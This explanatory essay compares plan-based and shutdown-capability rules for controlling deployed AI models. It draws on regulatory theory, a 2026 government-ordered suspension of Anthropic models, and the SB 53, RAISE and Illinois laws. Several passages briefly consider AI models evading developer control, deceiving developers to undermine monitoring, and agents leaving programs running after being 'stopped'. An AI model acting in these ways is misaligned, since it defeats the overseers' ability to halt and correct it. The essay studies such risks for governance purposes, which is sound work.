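# Management-Based and Prescriptive Rules for Keeping Control of Deployed AI

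## The two kinds of rule and what control of a deployed model involves

Safety rules can be management-based or prescriptive. A management-based rule requires a firm to analyse its own risks and to write and follow a plan to manage them, but leaves the plan's content largely to the firm. A prescriptive rule names the specific measure, device or capability that the firm must have. Governments have long used both kinds to regulate industries such as food processing and chemicals, and lawmakers who want artificial intelligence to stay under human control now face the same choice. They can require AI companies to write and follow risk plans (a plan requirement), to be able to stop, suspend or limit a model already in use (a shutdown requirement), or both.

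The two kinds of rule can fail in different ways. Under a management-based rule, a company may write an impressive plan and carry on as before, while under a prescriptive rule it may build a working off switch that is irrelevant to the accident that eventually happens. AI laws of both kinds are new, so most of the evidence on how often these failures occur comes from older industries.

### Plans, devices and results

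A third type, performance-based regulation, sets a required result and lets the firm choose how to reach it. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) distinguishes the three types by whether the government intervenes at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work.

Prescriptive rules (Coglianese and Lazer call them "technology-based") apply at the acting stage. For example, a rule may require a workplace to put up a hazard sign in certain colours, which an inspector can check by looking at the sign. Performance-based rules apply to output. A rule of this kind may require a toaster to pass an electric shock test but let the maker choose how to insulate it.

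Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, has issued rules since 1996 that require meat and poultry plants to run a system called Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points. The plant charts its process from the arrival of food onward and lists what could contaminate the food at each stage. It then identifies the "critical control points", the steps where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For each one, the plant sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, decides how often to check it, and writes down what staff will do when a batch misses it. The plan needs no advance approval, but inspectors may read it and the plant's records and take their own samples. The plant breaks the law if its plan falls short of the government's criteria or if it ships contaminated food. The plant chooses its own limits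 and methods, and Coglianese and Lazer think this arrangement works best where firms differ from one another and regulators cannot easily measure results.

People in the field use these labels loosely. Some regulators say "performance-based" when they mean a duty to run a safety management programme. Such a duty is also prescriptive in the ordinary sense, since it tells managers what to do. Coglianese later proposed a classification that avoids this confusion, and a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, adopted it for a study of high-hazard industries.

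### Means or ends, one step or the final harm

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* classifies rules along two dimensions. A rule commands either an action (a means) or a result (an end), and it addresses either one step in the chain of causes that leads to the harm ("micro") or the final harm itself ("macro"). The hundreds of US car safety standards, on lighting, braking, stability and so on, are micro rules because each addresses one factor in crashes. A macro rule directs the firm's attention to the whole problem and lets it work out which factors matter.

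| Type | Examples from other industries | Usual label | Hypothetical AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Install a particular type of valve | Prescriptive | Fit a cut-off switch of a set design in every data centre that runs the model |
| Micro-ends | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time | Performance-based | Show in a drill that the model stops within ten minutes |
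| Macro-means | Analyse threats; set up and carry out a safety management programme | Management-based | Write and follow a plan for catastrophic risks |
| Macro-ends | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | General duty, liability | Pay for any catastrophe the model causes |

A plan requirement is a macro-means rule. "Be able to stop the model" is harder to place. It is a micro rule because it deals only with halting a model that is doing damage, and not with whether the model should have been released. But it mixes means and ends. It requires every covered developer to have a specific function, whatever the developer's own risk analysis concludes, as a prescriptive rule would, but it leaves the engineering open, as a performance-based rule does. The evacuation rule in the table is similar, since the owner must be able to empty the building but may do it with wider stairs or more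 exits. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) announced in July 2026, takes this form. It would require a "technical capability to throttle, suspend, or shut them down" without specifying a design.

Drafters can make such a rule more performance-based by adding a time limit and a compulsory drill, or more prescriptive by specifying a switch. With neither, an inspector has little evidence of compliance. Unlike a valve, which an inspector can see, the ability to stop a model serving millions of people can be confirmed only by trying it.

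### Where a deployed model runs

A trained AI model consists of its model weights, a very large set of numbers. Running the weights on computers to produce answers or actions is called inference, and whoever holds a copy of the weights and has enough hardware can do it. Deployment means putting the model to use, and it takes four main forms:

- In a hosted service, people use the developer's own website or app, and inference happens on machines that the developer owns or rents.
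- Through a programming interface (API), a customer's software sends requests to the model and gets answers back. The weights stay with the developer or with a cloud company that serves the model on its behalf.
- Some customers run a copy themselves, inside their own systems. Governments do this for classified work.
- A developer may publish the weights for anyone to download. People call such models open-weight.

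Controlling a deployed model involves several separate actions, of which full shutdown is the bluntest. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists options for developers, drawing on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. A developer can block particular users or admit only an approved list, cap the number of requests per hour, or ban certain uses. It can disable a capability, for instance by filtering out answers that look like malware or removing the model's access to the web. It can also withdraw the model from the market, cut the power to the machines or destroy the weights. To keep the work going while the model is restricted, the developer can revert to an earlier version, provided that version lacks the fault, or the customer can hand the task back to people if it still has people who can do it.

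Who can do these things depends on where the weights are.

| Action | Hosted service | Programming interface | Copy run by a customer | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Developer | Developer, or the cloud company serving the model | Customer | Each holder, for its own copy |
| Cut off users | Developer | Developer can cut off a customer; the customer can cut off its own users | Customer | Each holder, for its own users |
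| Throttle | Developer | Developer, cloud company or customer | Customer | Each holder |
| Disable a capability | Developer | Developer; the customer can remove tools from its own software | Customer | Each holder, and any other holder can ignore the change |
| Revert to an earlier version | Developer | Developer, or the customer if the old version is still on offer | Customer, if it kept the old version | Each holder, if it kept the old version |
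| Hand the task back to people | User | Customer | Customer | Each holder |

A US government order tested a developer's control of its hosted models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version for a few trusted partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the company received an order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it stopped both models for everybody. It left its other models running. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped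 at 9:59 pm, about four and a half hours after the order arrived. This is one user's record, and the interval includes the time managers and lawyers took to decide what to do, so it is weak evidence of how fast the engineers could have acted.

Access came back in stages. The government first let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, in effect an approved list. Fable 5 returned on 1 July on Anthropic's own products, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. By then the company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique that had alarmed officials in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, but it also stops a larger number of harmless requests. Anthropic thus used most of the actions in the table within three weeks. It fell short on the most selective one, cutting off a particular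 group of users, because that requires being able to tell who belongs to the group.

A developer has far less power over copies that a customer runs. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over the company's ban on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court it has no visibility into its models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them. Although Anthropic had an obvious interest in arguing this, the government's lawyer did not dispute it before another federal judge, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. That judge said she saw no evidence that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery, the trade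 publication MeriTalk reported. The government worried that the company might use software updates to interfere with military operations. A shutdown requirement that reached these copies would therefore give the developer the kind of power this customer regarded as a threat.

Once people download a model's weights, the developer can no longer control how they use it. They run the model on their own machines, which send nothing back to the developer, so it cannot close their accounts or refuse their requests. They can also copy the model and share it, and those copies keep working even if the developer deletes its own. A licence may forbid dangerous uses, but a court order helps only against holders who can be found, and a cloud company can stop only the copies on its own machines. For these reasons O'Brien, Ee and Williams excluded open models from their proposals, calling the restrictions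 "largely unenforceable" there. The same limits apply to leaked or stolen weights. The gap is large because Chinese developers keep releasing open-weight models that rival Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Stopping a model can also cause harm. O'Brien, Ee and Williams warn that in some industries the sudden loss of a model could lead to deaths, and they suggest exempting safety-critical customers in advance or arranging fallback systems for them. They also note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Both were easy to withdraw because hardly anyone depended on them yet.

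### Compliance, behaviour and harm

A law can succeed in one sense and fail in another, so it matters which outcome a study measured. A firm may comply with the text of the law, it may change its behavior because of the law, and harm may decrease. Coglianese and Lazer use "effectiveness" only for the last of these, the law's impact on its social goal.

A firm can comply with a requirement to plan without changing what it does, as the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 shows. The Act requires firms to analyse how toxic chemicals move through their plants, write a plan for using less of them, and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. It does not require them to follow the plan or meet any target, as Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out in *Management-Based Strategies*. A factory could file a certified plan, keep using as much solvent as before, and still comply. Meeting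 a plan requirement with documents that change nothing in the firm is called paper compliance. Most plan requirements do oblige the firm to follow its plan, which makes paper compliance harder, but a firm that writes its own plan can write an undemanding one.

A shutdown requirement tends to be weakest after the developer has complied with it. A developer that had no way to stop its model changes its behaviour by building one, but this reduces harm only if somebody notices the problem, decides to act and stops the model before the damage is done, and only if the developer controls the dangerous copy. Stopping inference also does not affect code that the model has already installed on someone else's computer.

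### Comparing firms before and after a law

Economists estimate a law's effect with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in harm from regulated firms with the change from unregulated ones over the same period. A fall in harm after the law takes effect proves little by itself, because harm might have fallen anyway. Comparing the two groups at a single moment also proves little, since they may have differed from the start.

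Suppose that one state begins to require safety plans from its chemical plants and a neighbouring state does not. (The numbers are invented.) In the first state, accidents fall from 10 per plant per year to 6. In the second they fall from 9 to 7 over the same period, perhaps because equipment everywhere has improved. The estimated effect of the law is the change among regulated plants minus the change among unregulated ones:

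(6 − 10) − (7 − 9) = −2

The law's estimated effect is two fewer accidents per plant, and the remaining drop of two would have happened without it. The method assumes that without the law both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether accidents per plant changed by similar amounts in the two groups in the years before the law.

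The estimate can mislead for several reasons. If lawmakers pick out the plants with the worst recent records, some of those plants were just unlucky and would have improved without the law. If plants in the neighbouring state copy the new plans, the comparison understates the effect. A law that makes firms report accidents more fully can seem to cause accidents. The estimate also applies only to the outcome measured, so a study that counts written plans doesn't estimate the effect on injuries.

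This method is poorly suited to AI. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they sell much the same products everywhere, so a law in one large market may change what they do in every market and leave no unregulated group for comparison. The catastrophes lawmakers most want to prevent are also so rare that a count of them would probably be zero both before and after any law. Researchers can more easily measure whether companies comply and whether they behave differently, but would then have to argue separately that the change in behaviour makes anyone safer.

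## The theoretical case for each kind of rule

Lawmakers have few AI companies to compare, so they have to rely on theory more than they would for meat plants. Later writers on plan requirements, including those who write about AI, often start from the theory that Coglianese and Lazer set out in 2003. It begins with the cost of finding out what works and checking that firms do it. If regulators could learn everything about every firm for free, any type of rule would work. They could list the right equipment for each factory, tax each harm at the right rate, or tell whether a plan was good. A firm usually understands its own operations better than the government does, but it has little reason to spend money on other people's safety or to reveal what it knows.

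### Similar firms and measurable results

A prescriptive rule works if regulators can find a measure that suits nearly every firm. Coglianese and Lazer think regulators can do this at reasonable cost only when most firms operate in similar ways and their technology changes little from year to year. Fruit juice makers are too varied for this. The US Food and Drug Administration observed that no two of them have the same ingredients, technique or plant, even when they make comparable products. In such an industry, a rule requiring specific equipment would make some firms buy things they don't need and leave hazards at other firms unaddressed. It would also give firms no reason to look for a cheaper or better method.

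A performance-based rule works only if the government can measure the result, or something that tracks it closely. For example, regulators can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs. Bacteria in meat are harder to regulate this way, because plants sometimes have to ship the meat before the laboratory results come back. Chemical accidents are harder still. They are rare, so a plant with a clean record may just have been lucky, and no laboratory test shows whether it handles chemicals safely.

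| | Government can measure results cheaply | Government cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Firms are alike and technology is stable | Prescriptive or performance-based | Prescriptive |
| Firms vary or technology keeps changing | Performance-based | Management-based |

Where results are measurable, Coglianese and Lazer generally expect a performance-based rule to cost less than a prescriptive one, because each firm can pick its cheapest method. They recommend management-based rules mainly for problems that neither performance-based nor prescriptive rules can handle. But they add in footnotes that good management may sometimes do more than any available device, even in a uniform industry. They also note there that regulators can apply the theory to one part of a problem at a time, since some parts may be easy to measure, or similar across firms, even when the rest is not.

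Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge a problem with the theory. Officials who know too little about an industry to say what equipment it needs probably also know too little to tell a good plan from a bad one.

### Why a firm may plan badly or ignore its plan

Coglianese and Lazer model a firm under a plan requirement as making two decisions. It first decides whether to plan. Planning has a known cost, Cp, but the firm does not yet know what it will find, so it can only estimate the payoff from carrying out the plan, E(M). Once it has planned, it learns the actual payoff, M, which may be negative, and decides whether to go ahead. The government can impose an expected penalty for not planning, P1, and another for planning but not acting, P2. (An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the government catches the firm.)

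Without penalties, the firm plans if E(M) is greater than Cp, and it carries out the plan if M is greater than zero. What the government has to enforce depends on which condition fails.

| Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the government must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with enough openness to see what the firm found |
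| No | No | Both |

The Massachusetts toxics law requires factories to plan how they could use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. It is based on the assumption that a lack of planning is the only obstacle. Its supporters hoped that factories forced to look for reductions would find some that saved money. In one survey, about 80% of factories said they had carried out at least some of the projects they found. Because the factories reported this themselves, and one small project was enough to count, the survey shows that planning can prompt action but not how much action it prompts.

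Coglianese and Lazer think firms more often lack both incentives. A meat plant has some interest in selling clean meat, but illnesses are hard to trace to a particular plant, so it loses little by skimping on the analysis and the precautions. AI developers are probably in a similar position. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how specific AI regulation should be, argues that market pressure will push them to underinvest in safety, and that the harm to outsiders could exceed what they can pay in compensation.

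Penalties for not acting can also discourage a firm from looking for problems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that planning turns up an improvement worth $1 million to the firm. The expected payoff is $100,000, and if planning costs less than that, the firm plans voluntarily. Now add a 10% chance that planning turns up a hazard which the government will make the firm spend $2 million to fix:

0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

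The firm now has a reason to avoid looking for hazards and, if the law makes it look, to hide what it finds. Governments have firms write their own plans because insiders can spot hazards that an inspector would miss, but those hazards are also the easiest to leave out of the plan. An AI developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities faces the same temptation, because a bad result may oblige it to delay a profitable release.

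Enforcement therefore depends on officials who can judge whether a plan is good. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could check only whether the plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. The review covered less than 1% of all plants, but a failure rate this high is hard to attribute to a few bad firms.

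An AI regulator would have far fewer plans to read. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Judging the plans would be harder because, as *From Principles to Rules* points out, the companies have most of the expertise, as well as private information about what the models can do and how well the safety measures work.

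Even a competent plan may not change much. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash summarise a workshop where scholars, officials and managers discussed why. One speaker, Robert Kagan, had studied paper mills in four countries and sorted their managers into five types, from "true believers", who went well beyond the law, to "laggards", who resisted even their basic legal duties. The committed firms polluted less, but participants could not agree on how much of this came from managers' attitudes and how much from the firms' formal systems. If attitudes matter most, a law that requires laggards to adopt formal systems will mainly produce documents.

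Management-based rules can lead to paper compliance because inspectors can observe forms, training sessions and audits much more easily than commitment. A firm that goes through the motions may pass, while one that does more but writes less down may fail. Many participants also doubted that planning alone would make a firm invest heavily or change its business strategy, and several thought planning works best when firms fear tougher regulation. For an AI developer, holding back a model may be that large a change.

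### The case against fixed rules for AI

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum apply this theory to AI and firmly favour management-based rules. They liken prescriptive rules to guardrails, which are fixed beside a road whose course the builders already know. Management-based rules are more like a leash, which lets a dog explore but protects passers-by only if somebody keeps hold of it. They argue that the law should likewise leave AI firms free to try new things while requiring their staff to watch for risks throughout a system's life.

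A main argument against prescriptive rules for AI is that rules have to generalise. A regulator who writes a design standard assumes a fairly stable class of products that cause similar problems for reasons people understand. AI systems differ in how they work, what data they learn from and what people use them for, and developers keep changing them. Their harms also vary widely. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car detected a woman 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Google's photo software reportedly labelled Black people as gorillas. It is hard to think of a single design standard that would have prevented both.

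A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it was written for. If a regulator bans developers from using race as an input, a model may still discriminate by relying on postcodes, and the ban may make this discrimination harder for the developer to notice. Coglianese and Crum want firms instead to document what a system is for, identify how it could fail, test it, monitor it after release and open their records to auditors. They suggest that an outside reviewer might have told the car's developer to test more at night. This is a guess, but it illustrates how a plan can deal with a hazard no regulator had listed.

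General performance tests face a different obstacle, which is that a regulator would have to decide how to measure safety and how much of it is enough. Coglianese's earlier essay in The Regulatory Review, *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, points out that standard-setting bodies call for algorithms to be "fair", "safe" and "explainable" without saying how to measure these qualities.

The variety of AI doesn't lead everyone to favor requiring plans. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that general-purpose models share technical properties but no common purpose. It concludes that rules for models tend to be broad but shallow, and that governments should regulate particular applications and their effects instead.

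Coglianese and Crum also allow exceptions to their argument. They think it reasonable to require AI-assisted car brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes, and they can imagine a rule requiring chatbots to refer users who ask about self-harm to a crisis line. They see such targeted rules as additions to a plan requirement, which they consider necessary in every case.

### Whether shutdown is an exception

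Coglianese and Crum do not discuss shutdown, and their argument fits it poorly. They are concerned with the variety of things models do, but a developer can stop a hosted model by halting inference, whatever its users are doing. Only a few developers run frontier models, and they do so in broadly similar ways. Methods for halting a computer process also change much less than the models themselves, which change quickly. A developer can demonstrate a stop, and an inspector can time it.

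Both of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions seem to hold for this one function, so their theory supports a prescriptive rule or, better, a performance-based one with a time limit and a drill. A lawmaker could accept the whole case for plans elsewhere and still impose this requirement, which would be much like the brake test.

*From Principles to Rules* offers another way to check this conclusion. It recommends deciding how specific each requirement should be by asking how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and whether firms' interests match the public's. On this basis, it advised in 2024 that a duty to have a frontier safety policy should stay fairly abstract, partly because experts disagreed widely about which safety measures suited which dangerous capabilities. For shutdown, two of these criteria favour a specific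 rule. It is much clearer what the developer has to be able to do, and the developer's interests conflict with the public's because it loses revenue and customers in an outage.

The risk itself is less well understood. A drill measures how fast the developer can stop the model, not how much harm the stop prevents. Coglianese and Lazer accept a substitute measure only if it correlates well with the real outcome. Stopping within ten minutes should prevent a lot of harm if the damage builds up over hours, but very little if the damage is done within a minute. Nobody has a good estimate of how common each kind of AI accident will be.

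A rule may also require what companies can already do. Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June 2026, though no law had required it to prepare for a shutdown. A shutdown requirement would help such a company by making stops faster and practice regular. It would matter more for a developer that had never built the capability.

One objection is that customers differ, and some can do without a model far more safely than others. Every developer can have the same ability to stop a model, but when to use it, which customers to cut off first and what they should fall back on will differ from one service to another. US regulation of chemical plants suggests a way to handle this. The Environmental Protection Agency requires each plant to write clear steps for emergency shutdown and for starting up again afterwards, and to give its workers refresher training at least every three years.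 The agency specifies which procedures a plant must have, and the plant decides what goes in them. An AI law could likewise require developers to be able to stop a model and to make their own plans for using that ability.

Released weights are a more serious problem. A developer cannot stop copies that other people run, so lawmakers must either exempt open-weight models or effectively ban their release. An exemption would let a developer escape the rule by publishing its weights. Coglianese and Nash warn of similar behaviour among factories, which may cut their use of a chemical to just below the level that triggers a planning duty without becoming much safer. Few companies would give away a valuable model just to avoid a shutdown drill, but those that already publish their weights would be outside the rule. A plan requirement has an advantage here because it can apply before release, when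 the developer can still decide to withhold the weights.

Specifications also go out of date. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which makes a case for regulating frontier AI in the UK, calls for a regulator that can adapt its rules so that requirements do not "ossify". American nuclear regulation is a precedent. It began with detailed requirements for reactors, which did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island and which critics thought too burdensome, and it moved towards broader principles from the 1990s. A shutdown rule written for chatbots might define stopping as refusing new requests. An AI agent, which carries out long tasks with little supervision, might meet that definition while programs it had started on other machines kept running. A rule that specifies the result would stay useful for longer than one that specifies a method of shutdown, but somebody would still have to update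 the definition of "stopped", which a regulator can usually do faster than a legislature.

These objections limit what a shutdown requirement can cover and how detailed it should be, but they do not show that hosted models are too varied for any such requirement.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on two things, how many deployments a device suits and how many firms plan seriously. Suppose a device rule fits 40% of deployments and cuts harm by 80% where it fits, but does nothing elsewhere. If every deployment causes the same amount of harm, the total falls by 32%:

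0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32

A plan rule covers every deployment. Suppose a firm that plans in earnest cuts its harm by 60%, while a firm that only produces the documents cuts it by nothing. If a share *s* of firms plan in earnest, and all firms are the same size, harm falls by 0.60 × *s*. The plan rule does better only if

0.60 × *s* > 0.32, so *s* > 0.53

or when more than about 53% of firms plan in earnest. With twelve firms, that means at least seven.

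| Deployments the device fits | Firms planning in earnest | Fall in harm, device rule | Fall in harm, plan rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 32% | 18% |
| 40% | 70% | 32% | 42% |
| 95% | 70% | 76% | 42% |
| 95% | 100% | 76% | 60% |

If inspections and audits raise the share of firms that plan in earnest from 30% to 70%, the plan rule does better than the device rule. But once the device fits more than 75% of deployments, the plan rule can't do better even if every firm plans in earnest, because 0.75 × 0.80 is 0.60, the most the plan rule can achieve. A shutdown requirement might fit nearly all hosted models, but a much smaller share of deployments if lawmakers also count downloaded copies and those that customers run themselves.

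The result also depends heavily on the 80%, which may be too high for a stop mechanism because somebody has to notice the problem in time. If the mechanism prevented only 20% of the harm where it fits, harm would fall by just 19% even at 95% coverage, and a plan rule would do better if about a third of firms planned in earnest. The 30% and 70% are also guesses. Lori Bennear found that factories under planning laws cut their toxic releases by more than comparable factories did, which suggests that some firms plan in earnest, but her finding doesn't provide a figure for AI.

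The model makes several simplifications that could change the answer. It leaves out the burden of compliance, although one participant in Coglianese and Nash's workshop put the paperwork for the chemical accident rule at close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year. It also assumes that harm is spread evenly across deployments. If the 40% of deployments that the device fits caused 70% of the harm, the device rule would cut harm by 56% instead of 32%. Finally, it leaves out changes over time. Devices become obsolete, and The Regulatory Review essay warns that firms which take planning seriously at first may later treat it as "rote paperwork".

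The largest omission is that a government can use both rules. Suppose each rule removes its usual share of whatever harm the other leaves. With the device fitting 40% of deployments and 30% of firms planning in earnest, the combined fall is 44%:

1 − (0.68 × 0.82) = 0.44

If 70% of firms plan in earnest, it is 61%. The true gain could be smaller, because earnest planners might have installed the device anyway. It could also be larger, because a stop mechanism is of little use until a firm knows how to spot trouble and who may order a stop. The Department of Agriculture similarly combines the two approaches by adding limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its hazard-planning rule. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that the more a government specifies, the more it gives up the flexibility that made a plan rule attractive.

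## What AI laws requiring risk plans demand

Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have chosen to require risk plans from the companies that train the most capable AI models. If Coglianese and Lazer are right, such laws work only when officials can recognise a bad plan and companies face consequences for ignoring a good one. The laws differ on both points, although New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording.

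### Whom California's law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, has to write a plan. Frontier developers with less revenue must still publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

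The plan only has to cover catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm that builds up over many small incidents, such as bad medical advice to thousands of separate users, falls outside the definition.

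Loss of control is therefore one of the dangers a plan must address. The law also covers open-weight models, because its definition of deployment includes letting other people copy or modify a model. A large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessment no later than the day it releases the weights, while it can still decide not to release them.

### Ten topics for the framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The document has to describe how the company approaches ten topics:

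- using national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards according to the test results
- reviewing the results and the safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
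- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing the risks of the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round oversight

These are headings, and the company decides what goes under them, including the thresholds, the tests, the safeguards and the amount of risk it will accept. SB 53 does not stop a company from releasing a model that failed every test, unless the company's own framework rules that out. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the item on outside parties as a policy commitment in the company's own words rather than a duty to hire an auditor. A framework could presumably state that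 the company uses no outside assessors.

The list does not include shutdown, although California's legislators had passed a shutdown duty a year earlier in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The topics on incidents and on models that evade oversight are obvious places for a company to explain how it would stop a model, but it may also leave the subject out.

### Following the plan and changing it

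Unlike the Massachusetts toxics law, SB 53 requires the company to carry out its plan. Legislators noted in the bill's findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the main change for those companies is that California can now fine them for failing to follow their frameworks.

A duty to comply with its own plan is stricter for a company the more precise the plan is, which gives the company a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to withdraw a model within an hour risks a penalty if it takes three, while a rival that promises only "an appropriate response" risks almost nothing. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a penalty for not acting on a plan similarly discourages a firm from finding hazards.

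A company can also change its framework without any official's approval. It must review the framework at least once a year, and after any material change it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. Suppose a developer's framework rules out releasing any model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and its next model could do so. The text appears to let the company amend the framework, release the model and publish its reasons within 30 days of the change. The main check would be criticism from rivals, journalists and employees, who could compare the two versions. Their comparison might be incomplete, because a company may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what it removed and keeps the original for five years.

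### Incident reports and fines

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

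The definition of an incident leaves out most near misses. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to undermine monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that lost control of a model for a day and regained it before anyone was hurt might have nothing to report.

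Staff who work on these risks can fill some of the gap. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the state's Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one.

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that has to write a plan, this is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Compare it with what obeying the plan might cost. Suppose that a framework requires a company to delay a release, which would lose it $20 million in profit, and that the Attorney General has a 50% chance of finding out if it goes ahead anyway. (Only the size of the fine is real.) The expected penalty is

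0.5 × $1 million = $0.5 million

which is far too small to change the decision. The Attorney General might find several violations in one episode, for example by adding a false statement about compliance to the breach itself, and bad publicity could cost the company more than any fine. But the fine alone would deter a company only from breaches that save it very little.

The chance of detection may be low as well. SB 53 provides for no inspectors and gives officials no right to test a model. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text supports this criticism. The Office of Emergency Services must review the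 incident reports it receives, but most of the information that could reveal a breach comes from the company.

### New York adds an office and Illinois adds an auditor

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter than SB 53 but ended up similar to it. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

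The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same ten topics as California's SB 53 but is stricter in some small ways. A company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The company has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and it needs the state's agreement to send its summaries of internal risks less often than every three months.

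The larger difference is that New York's Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with broad rulemaking and enforcement authority, and California's law has no equivalent. The Act's framework duties do not include official approval or rejection, but the office might use its rulemaking power to explain, for instance, how much detail it expects in a framework. Its effectiveness will depend largely on whether it hires people who can tell a good safety test from a bad one. The Department has no obvious prior expertise in this, though it will have only a few companies to study.

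Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in early July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. No other American law does, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

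The auditor mainly checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good. The Department of Agriculture's meat inspectors had the same limitation. But the Illinois auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. A careful auditor might discover that nobody on duty at night has the authority to order a model taken offline, even if the framework doesn't cover this.

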